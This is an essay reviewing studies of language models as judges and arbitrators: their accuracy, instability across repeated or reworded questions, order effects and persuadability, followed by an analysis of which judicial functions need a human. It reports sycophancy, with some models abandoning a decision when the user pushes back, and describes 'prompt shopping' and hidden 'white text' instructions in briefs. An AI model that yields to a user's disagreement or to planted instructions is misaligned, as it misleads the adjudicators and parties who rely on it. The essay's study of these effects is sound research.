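| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the friends' home state in every run, which is right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. A court that relied on it would have been consistent but would have decided every Wyoming case wrongly.

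The judges' wrong rulings seem to have two main causes. The first is a mistake about dates. The driver moved to another state after the accident, and in 14 of their 26 wrong South Dakota rulings the judges wrote that the friends did not share a home state, usually because of that move. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings. The second cause may be a dislike of the cap. Only 31% of the judges applied Kansas law, though it was the correct choice for 46% of them. The two judges who avoided the cap in Wyoming both relied on a public policy exception.

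How many of these rulings were wrong is debatable. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has a single correct answer, because it tells judges to consider several connections. One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Without the South Dakota cases, 13 judges remain, and 10 of them followed Wyoming's rule. GPT-5 still did better, but the difference is then three judges' rulings, made in 50 minutes without a law clerk.

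GPT-5's perfect score also covers less than it seems to, because its 200 runs were all on eight versions of one dispute. But Posner and Saran read all the reasons it gave and found no invented authorities or errors of logic. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues found that language models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to legal questions. Those models were older and answered from memory, whereas GPT-5 had the full text of every cited case in its prompt.

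### How often judges disagree

The same data are a rare measure of how much judges differ on identical files. According to the counts Posner and Saran reproduce, the judges split on six of the eight versions. In one version, six judges chose Kansas law and seven chose Nebraska law, a difference that would have changed the plaintiff's award by $500,000. Across the four South Dakota versions, two judges picked at random from those who had read the same file would have disagreed about 45% of the time.

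This is a high rate for a fairly routine question, and real courts probably do better, since judges have more time and can consult colleagues. But the rate is a fairer baseline for AI than a judge who always gets the law right. It also means that a litigant's result already depends partly on which judge the court assigns.

### The same question, asked again

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that chance played some part in the answers of the leading language models of 2024. The paper compared the models to James Shull, a judge whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed in 2007 after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin.

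Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US federal appeals in which a judge had dissented, since those cases usually raise a difficult question. A separate model condensed each case to about 650 words of facts and arguments and changed the names, so that the models being tested would be less likely to recall the real outcome. They then asked each model 20 times which side should win. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero.

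Even so, the models sometimes answered the same question differently. At least one of the 20 answers differed from the others on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. This measure is strict because one different answer is enough to make a question "unstable". A model that gives the less common answer 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of giving it at least once in 20 tries. The models may therefore have given the same answer a large majority of the time on many of the unstable questions.

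A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently from one run to the next. The courts were similarly divided on these close questions. When a panel of three splits 2–1, two of the three pairs of judges disagree. But the parties to an appeal can see the dissent, whereas an arbitrator who asks a chatbot once gets one confident answer, with no sign that the next run might go the other way. Asking 20 times would take very little effort and would reveal the inconsistency.

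Newer models appear to answer more consistently, though nobody has repeated the same test on them. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked models from late 2025 to decide 15 split appeals from the facts and the legal question alone. The larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave their most common answer between 89% and 97% of the time, while the weakest small models did so a little over 70% of the time. Suttle and Lillis counted individual answers, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted questions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

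### The same question, reworded

A model may also change its answer when the user rewords the question. This matters because some American judges have already used models to help interpret words. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of a trampoline. He reasoned that models train on so much everyday writing that they can predict how ordinary people use words.

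In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes. They asked each question in nine ways, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes", and a request to agree or disagree that John was not covered. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some wordings would confuse people too, especially the double negatives. But when the researchers dropped the four most troublesome, the answers still agreed in only a third of the combinations.

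Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with over 1,300 Americans who had answered the same questions. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority in 83% of disputes when the cut-off was chosen to fit the human answers as well as possible. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. The researchers consider an error rate of one in six too high for a tool that judges would use.

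These results are limited evidence about current models, because most of the models tested were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them to test Newsom's argument about training data. GPT-4, the most capable model tested, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes. GPT-5 was much more consistent on a question with a clearer answer. When Posner and Saran reworded its instructions in the car-accident case, it still chose the correct law every time.

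Choi also tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretive questions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the phrasing considerably affected the answers across a range of models. Choi also found that different models disagree substantially, as Posner and Saran report, so the choice of model can affect the answer as much as the wording does.

Both effects make manipulation possible. In the steel dispute, the supplier's lawyers could ask several models dozens of versions of the question about "wilful default" and show the tribunal only the answer they liked. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". An arbitrator could also do it unintentionally, by rephrasing the question until the answer matched their first impression.

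### The better brief

Judges should be open to argument without simply siding with the more skilful advocate. Suttle and Lillis tried to measure how well AI models do this. They had four models write arguments for both sides of the same 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Then 20 set-ups of various models judged pairs of opposing arguments. Since the advocates were assigned sides at random, a judge that looked only at the merits should have ruled for each advocate about half the time.

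Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases two advocates win when they argue n cases against each other. It is 0 if they tie and 0.5 if one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, which the table shows for the pair of advocates with the widest gap. The table also gives the results of two further tests on five of the AI judges. In one, the researchers swapped the order in which the two sides appeared. In the other, they had the model decide without any arguments and then showed it an argument for the side it had rejected.

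| AI judge | Stronger advocate's win rate | Result changed when the order was swapped | Switched sides after reading one argument | Switched sides when the argument came as a reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
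| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano looks the most independent in the first column, but the other columns suggest that it could not tell a good argument from a bad one. Swapping the order changed its decision more than half the time. A low persuadability score is therefore a good sign only if the model's decisions are also consistent. The larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI come closer to that, but the stronger advocate still won about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time.

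Some of that is legitimate, because a better brief may contain a better legal point, and a judge ought to respond to it. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave one of the two a summary of the arguments that the lawyers had made in the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore affects the outcome, but they could not establish how much of the remaining effect comes from style.

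Human lawyers' judgments are of little use as a benchmark here. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in 100, barely better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o the worst, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The experiment included no human judges, so it doesn't show whether they would be less swayed by a strong advocate.

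The order of the arguments should make no difference. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it did, beyond the ordinary variation between runs, but this is clearer for some models than for others. Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the unusual answers were spread across the cases. Its 11% change after the order was swapped may therefore be noise. Claude Sonnet gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most 6% of cases, and its 18% change after the swap looks like a real effect. The result in the steel dispute could then depend on which side's brief the arbitrator pasted in first.

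The last column is about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Claude Sonnet rarely changed its decision when it read the opposing argument afresh, but it did so more than half the time when the same argument came as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 instead kept its decision slightly more often when the argument came from the user. Suttle and Lillis think the problem largely disappears when a model sees both briefs together, because there is then no single user to agree with. But adjudicators do not usually use chatbots that way. An arbitrator who tells a chatbot that they disagree with its first answer may only get their own opinion back, stated more confidently.

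None of these experiments tested dishonest filings, such as briefs with hidden instructions, so their figures do not measure the danger from the "white text" that English judges are warned about. The experiments also changed few personal details about the parties. Whether a party was a paramedic or a drug dealer did not affect GPT-5's decisions, but this was tested in only one dispute, and wider tests by Hu and colleagues found bias when they altered demographic details.

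### What counts as the right answer

In a few kinds of case, researchers can check a decision against what happened next. New York judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee when they decide on bail, and the court later learns whether the defendants it released came back. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Posner and Saran discuss, estimated that replacing the judges with a predictive model could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the steel arbitration, by contrast, later events will not show what "wilful default" meant. Researchers therefore have to score contract and liability cases against some other standard, and each standard can hide a different fault.

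| Score | Example | What a high score could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with what courts decided | The accuracy test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | The courts' own mistakes |
| Agreement with the experimenters' answer | The car accident in Posner and Saran | Other answers that the law allows |
| Agreement with lay readers | Purushothama and colleagues | Disagreement among the readers |
| The same answer every time | The repeated questions in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | The same mistake every time |
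| Resistance to the better advocate | Suttle and Lillis | Inability to follow an argument |

Agreement with courts is the easiest measure to collect, but it is often hard to interpret. On the 500 split appeals, the three models agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, but in each case at least one experienced judge had also disagreed with the court. The models agreed with each other much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the short summaries may have favored one side in each case, or that the models may have learned from similar texts.

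Expert graders can assess the reasoning as well as the result. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. Their written decisions named the wrong panel of judges and cited provisions that do not exist. The best decisions, notably GPT-4.1's, looked professional enough to convince a non-expert. GPT-4.1 also got every Wyoming case wrong. Stronger models have long since replaced it, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

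However, graders also disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. They all agreed where the marking rules were clear, but where the rules did not cover a point, the examiners split 2–1 between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models gave marks at or near the majority's. Marking an exam is simpler than deciding a case, but courts would face the same problem. If a court chose an AI judge for its agreement with human judges, the court would in effect adopt the majority's reading of every open question, and the minority's reading would almost disappear.

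Newsom made a similar assumption when he questioned ChatGPT. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning presupposes one correct answer, yet most critics have asked only whether the model can supply it. If only half of ordinary readers would call a trampoline landscaping, a model that answers "yes" is not wrong, but its answer hides a disagreement the judge needed to know about.

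Scoring AI against human judges also requires deciding what it should copy. The 31 judges in the war-crimes experiment leaned towards the sympathetic defendant and never mentioned it, so an AI system that matched them perfectly would favour sympathetic defendants without saying so. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge. AI could instead be held to the law as judges describe it, and by that standard the newest models Posner and Saran tested already did better than the judges.

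## Which parts of judging need a human, and why

If the newest models already follow the law more faithfully than judges in some experiments, the case for a human decision cannot rest only on humans doing the job better. People give two kinds of reason for wanting a human, often together. The first is competence, the belief that a person does the task better, which no longer applies if machines do it as well. The second is authority, the belief that a result should bind people only if someone entitled to decide produced it and others can hold that person to account. For example, even a perfectly accurate opinion poll could not replace an election, because the poll only predicts a choice that voters are entitled to make.

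Some parts of judging need a human because only a human has the legal authority to do them. Better models do not change this, but legislators can, by giving that authority to a machine. Under Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act, for example, a computer program's decision counts as the decision of the department's Secretary, as Sourdin notes in *Judge v Robot?* (2018).

### Managing, summarising and researching

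The reasons for requiring a human are weakest in preparatory work. Northern Ireland's online small-claims service had a processing centre that made orders under time-based rules, with a face-to-face hearing still available for the final decision. The argument for a person is that a small procedural choice can decide a case. If software refuses the steel supplier three more weeks to find an expert, the supplier may lose for lack of evidence. But the parties see a procedural order at once and can ask a person to reconsider it. Sourdin adds that judges settle disputes, explain the law to litigants and respond to them as people, which a timetable program would not do. Litigants who get little of this now would miss it less.

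AI summaries can omit material, though this risk shrinks as the tools improve. However good the summary is, the adjudicator must still read the documents the outcome depends on, because the authority to decide a case comes with a duty to hear it. Adjudicators have long used clerks' summaries to find those documents, and software can help in the same way.

Legal research needs a human almost entirely because AI still makes mistakes. A correct list of cases is just as good when an AI compiles it, and people will have less need to check each case as invented citations become rarer.

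### Judging credibility

Many lawyers think that only a person in the room can tell whether a witness is honest. Appeal courts often defer to a trial judge's findings because the trial judge saw the witnesses. Lord Leggatt, a UK Supreme Court judge, asked roughly 200 people at a conference whether demeanour may offer important information about a witness's honesty, and 85% said yes.

Research gives little support to the belief that people can reliably tell when someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they leaned towards believing people. If one witness in five lies, and a judge of average ability thinks a particular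 witness is lying, the chance that the judge is right is (0.2 × 0.47) ÷ (0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.39), or about 23%, up from 20% without the judge's impression.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs to find. Their analyses favoured the second explanation. This also counts against replacing the judge with a machine that scans faces and voices, since the machine would rely on the same faint signs.

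Participants in these experiments usually judged strangers from short statements, whereas a judge may have hours of cross-examination and a file of documents. But the extra material helps mainly because the judge can compare the witness's answers with the rest of the evidence. Leggatt himself wrote in a 2018 asylum ruling that demeanour is usually an unreliable guide to truthfulness. A language model can compare a transcript with thousands of emails without tiring. Competence is therefore a weak reason for having a human observer, except where a pause or tone of voice missing from the transcript changes the meaning of an answer.

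The better argument for human judges is about authority. Michael Kirby, an Australian judge whom Sourdin quotes, wrote in 1999 that people have a right to see a judge "struggling conscientiously, in public, with the detail of a case". Marilyn Warren, then chief justice of Victoria, thought the public would accept courts without a physical forum, because few people attend hearings and most follow the news online. Her reasoning holds for the general public but not for a defendant, who is usually in the room. Kirby's argument hardly applies to arbitration, which is private. Nor does anyone need to assess a live witness when the parties have agreed to a decision on documents.

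### Discretion, equity and mercy

The law sometimes lets an adjudicator choose among several outcomes (discretion) or soften a rule that would work unfairly (equity). When the Quebec Superior Court annulled Jeanniot's award, Justice Sheehan argued that computers are poorly suited to these choices. He said the fixed logic of programs is too rigid for discretion, and that algorithms generally cannot weigh human values whose application varies with the circumstances.

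Sheehan took the point almost word for word from Sourdin, who had taken it from Melissa Perry, an Australian judge who was discussing automated decisions by government agencies. Blake repeated it in June 2026 in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, a commentary for Canadian lawyers. The claim fits the software Perry had in mind. A program that rejects every claim filed after day 90 cannot take into account that the claimant was in hospital unless a programmer wrote an exception for illness.

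It does not fit a language model. A current model given the hospital records will usually notice them and can argue for or against leniency. Its typical faults are different, such as changing its answer when the question is reworded.

Human discretion has its own faults. Sourdin lists things that can influence a judge's decision, including tiredness, the time of day, what the judge has eaten and how attractive the people involved are. Some of this evidence is weak. The best-known study, of Israeli parole boards, found that prisoners were more likely to get parole just after meal breaks, but critics replied that the order of the cases was not random. Still, nobody can safely assume that a person weighs values better than a model does.

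The remaining argument is about authority. Suppose the buyer wins the steel arbitration but has wasted two hearing days on a hopeless point. The arbitrator may order the supplier to pay all of the buyer's legal costs, or only 80%. Both orders are lawful, so greater accuracy can't help a decision-maker choose between them. If the supplier has to pay 80%, it is because the person with the power to choose had a reason to choose that figure.

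One objection is that consistency matters more than personal choice in routine matters. Two buyers who behaved the same way should pay the same costs, and a model with published instructions might achieve that better than two arbitrators would. This is convincing for costs and interest, but much less so for a prison sentence or the custody of a child, where a wrong choice does great harm and the circumstances that matter are hard to list in advance.

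Mercy does not always involve looking at an individual, though it seems the most human function of all. In 1977 President Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders as a class. This was mercy because he had the power to punish them and gave it up. Likewise, if a court instructed a model to be lenient with first offenders, the officials who wrote the instruction would be showing mercy to a whole group in advance, and they should be the ones to answer for it.

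### Interpreting contested law and making precedent

Applying settled law to known facts is mainly a matter of competence, and models are already good at it. Contested law is harder because a court that settles an open question also settles it for people outside the case. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) worry that AI would change what people want from courts as well as how courts work. They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment in each case, with "codified justice", which favors standard rules over discretion.

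The shift they describe reinforces itself. AI decisions are cheap, consistent and seemingly impartial, so courts use AI first where the facts are easy to measure. Human judgment then begins to look slow and erratic, and legislators rewrite the law to suit AI. Their example is the old American rule that a killing may be murder if the killer had a "malignant heart". Deciding that takes moral judgment, so a legislature that wanted efficient automated trials would be tempted to replace the phrase with elements that software can measure. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt makes the related point that framing the law in terms of efficiency favours "what is countable over what counts".

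A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, applies the idea to football. Video evidence generally settles whether a goal was scored, but it is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off, where the referee traditionally judges what is fair. Using video for both may lead referees and spectators to treat fairness as a question with a correct answer that video can show.

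Re and Solow-Niederman wrote before large language models. A current model can discuss a "malignant heart" in ordinary prose, so legislators have less reason to rewrite the phrase for machines, but the pressure from cost remains. The models may also tend toward rules themselves, as the car-accident experiment suggested.

Others fear that the law would stop developing. Human judges change without anyone planning it, as they age, live through events and retire. Re and Solow-Niederman observe that the U.S. Supreme Court seemed to update its views at once after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. An AI judge might stay the same until somebody updated it. Crootof (*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, 2019) argues that building rules and procedures into software makes them harder to change, and that keeping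 a human judge alongside the software does not remove the danger.

*How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Van Grunsven, 2026) is about how the law helps people notice wrongs they had overlooked. In the mid-1970s, for example, several American federal trial judges dismissed claims by women whose supervisors had punished them for refusing sex, treating the matter as private. By 1986 the Supreme Court had recognised sexual harassment as sex discrimination. Software that predicted rulings from past cases would have kept dismissing the claims. Sourdin describes such a system, which predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy.

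A language model can follow an argument that no court has yet accepted, so the women's lawyers might have persuaded a model. The risk that a model would reject new arguments is greatest if a court chooses it for its agreement with past judgments. If every court used the same model, appeal courts would see fewer of the conflicting rulings that show them which questions are open. Lawyers could also exploit the same flaw in every courtroom. Volokh lists this kind of exploitation among the practical objections that an advocate of AI judges has to answer.

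These worries mainly concern the appeal courts that make precedent. They hardly apply to arbitrators, whose awards bind only the parties and are mostly confidential, or to trial judges in ordinary cases. The authority reason is strong for appeal courts because making precedent is a form of lawmaking. A law professor who writes better opinions than the judges still isn't entitled to make law for everyone else, and neither is an AI system that wins Volokh's opinion-writing contest. Re and Solow-Niederman think the most promising response is for governments to take a larger part in shaping the market for AI justice. That would reduce private companies' influence over legal values but increase the influence of governments, which are often parties to the cases.

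### Deliberating and writing reasons

Judges sometimes abandon a conclusion when they try to justify it in writing and find that the opinion "will not write". In 1957 Roger Traynor, a judge on California's Supreme Court, said that he knew no better test of a decision than "its articulation in writing, which is thinking at its hardest". Sheehan relied on the same idea, quoting the Supreme Court of Canada's 1999 statement that writing reasons can itself lead to a better decision.

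Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, expects AI to make this experience rarer. A tool that produces a plausible opinion for almost any conclusion removes most of the dead ends and some of the friction with law clerks, who may have stubborn views of their own.

One reply is that editing can also expose a bad first impression. A judge can ask the tool for the best case for the other side, or for the weak points in a draft, and may find that the planned opinion "wouldn't AI-write". Re accepts this, but thinks judges may deliberate better if they ask for competing arguments before making up their minds, and will deliberate worse if they decide quickly and then order an opinion. Re expects many to take the second, easier course, and suggests keeping strong writing tools from judges until they have seriously considered the opposing arguments. Nobody seems to have measured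 which effect is larger in real chambers. In an experiment Re cites, people who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a question shifted towards that side.

The claim that judges think by writing also counts against the use of clerks, who already draft the vast majority of American judicial opinions. If it were right, most American judges would have given up much of their thinking long ago. Some writing also adds nothing to a judge's thinking. Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph in a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing.

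If a person has to decide a case, that person has a reason to write at least the difficult passages, because drafting is a form of thinking. This does not establish that a person should decide. The argument based on authority is that the reasons for a decision must belong to whoever makes it. Sheehan quotes Re to show that the deciding court must itself offer a justification, even if others could supply one. In the next paragraph, which Sheehan does not quote, Re says that judicial authorship is "complex and qualified" and that judges often endorse reasons someone else wrote. Re's article therefore supports a duty to adopt the reasons knowingly, which is a weaker duty than writing them. Sheehan makes a similar exception, allowing others to take part in drafting if the decider keeps responsibility for it.

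Re also worries that persuasive opinions will become so easy to produce that nobody bothers to read them. Readers would then judge courts by their results and by which judges voted for them. Courts might give up AI writing tools to preserve their authority, and the public might admire human judges as it still admires chess grandmasters whom computers can beat. The comparison with chess is doubtful, because spectators want to watch a contest between people, while litigants want a correct decision and may not want to wait for a human performance. Re's proposal for automated dissents is more useful. A neutrally tested AI tool would write a dissent to every opinion, ideally circulated before the court decided. This would help most where a judge sits alone and has no colleague to disagree.

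When the members of a tribunal all rely on the same AI model, they lose the benefit of independent judgment. If each of three members would independently reach the right answer 80% of the time, the majority would be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three adopt the answer of one model that is right 80% of the time, the tribunal is right only 80% of the time, although the parties have paid for three opinions. This is a competence reason for keeping deliberation human, since a more accurate model could more than make up for the loss. The authority reason is that the parties or the law chose three people to persuade one another.

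### Answering for the result

Judges and arbitrators take responsibility for their decisions, but they seldom have to pay damages for their mistakes. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The girl was told that she was having her appendix out. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge for damages, because judges are immune for their judicial acts. American arbitrators have similar protection, and English arbitrators are liable only if they act in bad faith.

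Discipline and removal do more, though unevenly. The New York State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which Sheehan quoted, says that judges must exercise their powers "without undue or unauthorized reliance upon non-judges". A judge who lets someone else decide may therefore face discipline despite being immune from a lawsuit. A court can remove an arbitrator during a case, but removal has little effect once the award is final. The main penalty is losing future appointments, and confidentiality weakens it. A public judgment names Jeanniot, but Sheehan's orders imposed no personal penalty on him, while the parties had to start again.

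Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues in Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* that judicial opinions are exercises of government power, and that having one judge sign is only a convention. On this view, a signature is enough to make a document an official act, and a judge may properly sign a clerk's draft because the signature identifies who used the power, not who wrote the words.

Signing a decision makes a judge open to blame for it, but not necessarily responsible in any fuller sense. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that the debate about AI judges has concentrated on whether their decisions would be right and has neglected how decisions are reached, including whether anyone can answer for them. He does not conclude that AI could never replace a judge. He begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor, one who treats patients only after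 persuading them and one who simply prescribes. A judge who signs an unread draft is like the second doctor, because that judge cannot explain the decision or say what argument would have changed it.

In the Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official used a computer template to produce a letter telling a taxpayer that about A$839,000 would clear his debt, including interest. The tax office later demanded more interest. The Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and the official had not gone through one.

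The ruling supports the authority argument, but it hurt the taxpayer and let the government avoid being bound by its own letter. That outcome is the best objection to requiring a human mind behind every decision. A law that makes the agency responsible for its computer's decisions, as Australia's medicines law does, may protect people better. An institution can also pay compensation, withdraw a faulty model and reopen every case the model decided, which no individual signatory can do.

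When a court can take away someone's home or liberty, holding only the institution responsible for the decision does not seem enough. The losing party should be able to identify a person who considered the case and whom others can question, discipline or remove. In arbitration, the parties can decide how much this matters to them, if they have a real choice.

Requiring a judge to do everything personally could also leave less time for the functions where the reasons for a human are strongest. AI as Normal Technology, a research publication, predicts that if AI leads to many more lawsuits, judges will take longer to resolve disputes or delegate more to their assistants. The ratings below are judgements about the arguments, and they assume that the adjudicator has access to a current model.

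| Function | Type of reason | Strength of the case for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the case | Competence | Weak if a party can ask a person to reconsider |
| Summarising the record | Competence, plus the duty to hear | Weak for writing the summary, strong for reading the decisive documents |
| Researching law | Competence | Weak, apart from checking the results |
| Judging credibility | Competence, plus authority in public trials | Weak on documents, moderate for a defendant in court |
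| Interpreting and applying law | Competence for settled law, authority for precedent | Weak to moderate in ordinary cases, strong in appeal courts that make precedent |
| Exercising discretion | Authority | Moderate for costs, strong for liberty and family life |
| Deliberating | Both | Moderate, and stronger where the parties chose the panel |
| Writing reasons | Authority, plus competence if a person must decide | Moderate for drafting them, strong for understanding and adopting them |
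| Signing and answering for the result | Authority | Strong in court, dependent on the parties' agreement in arbitration |
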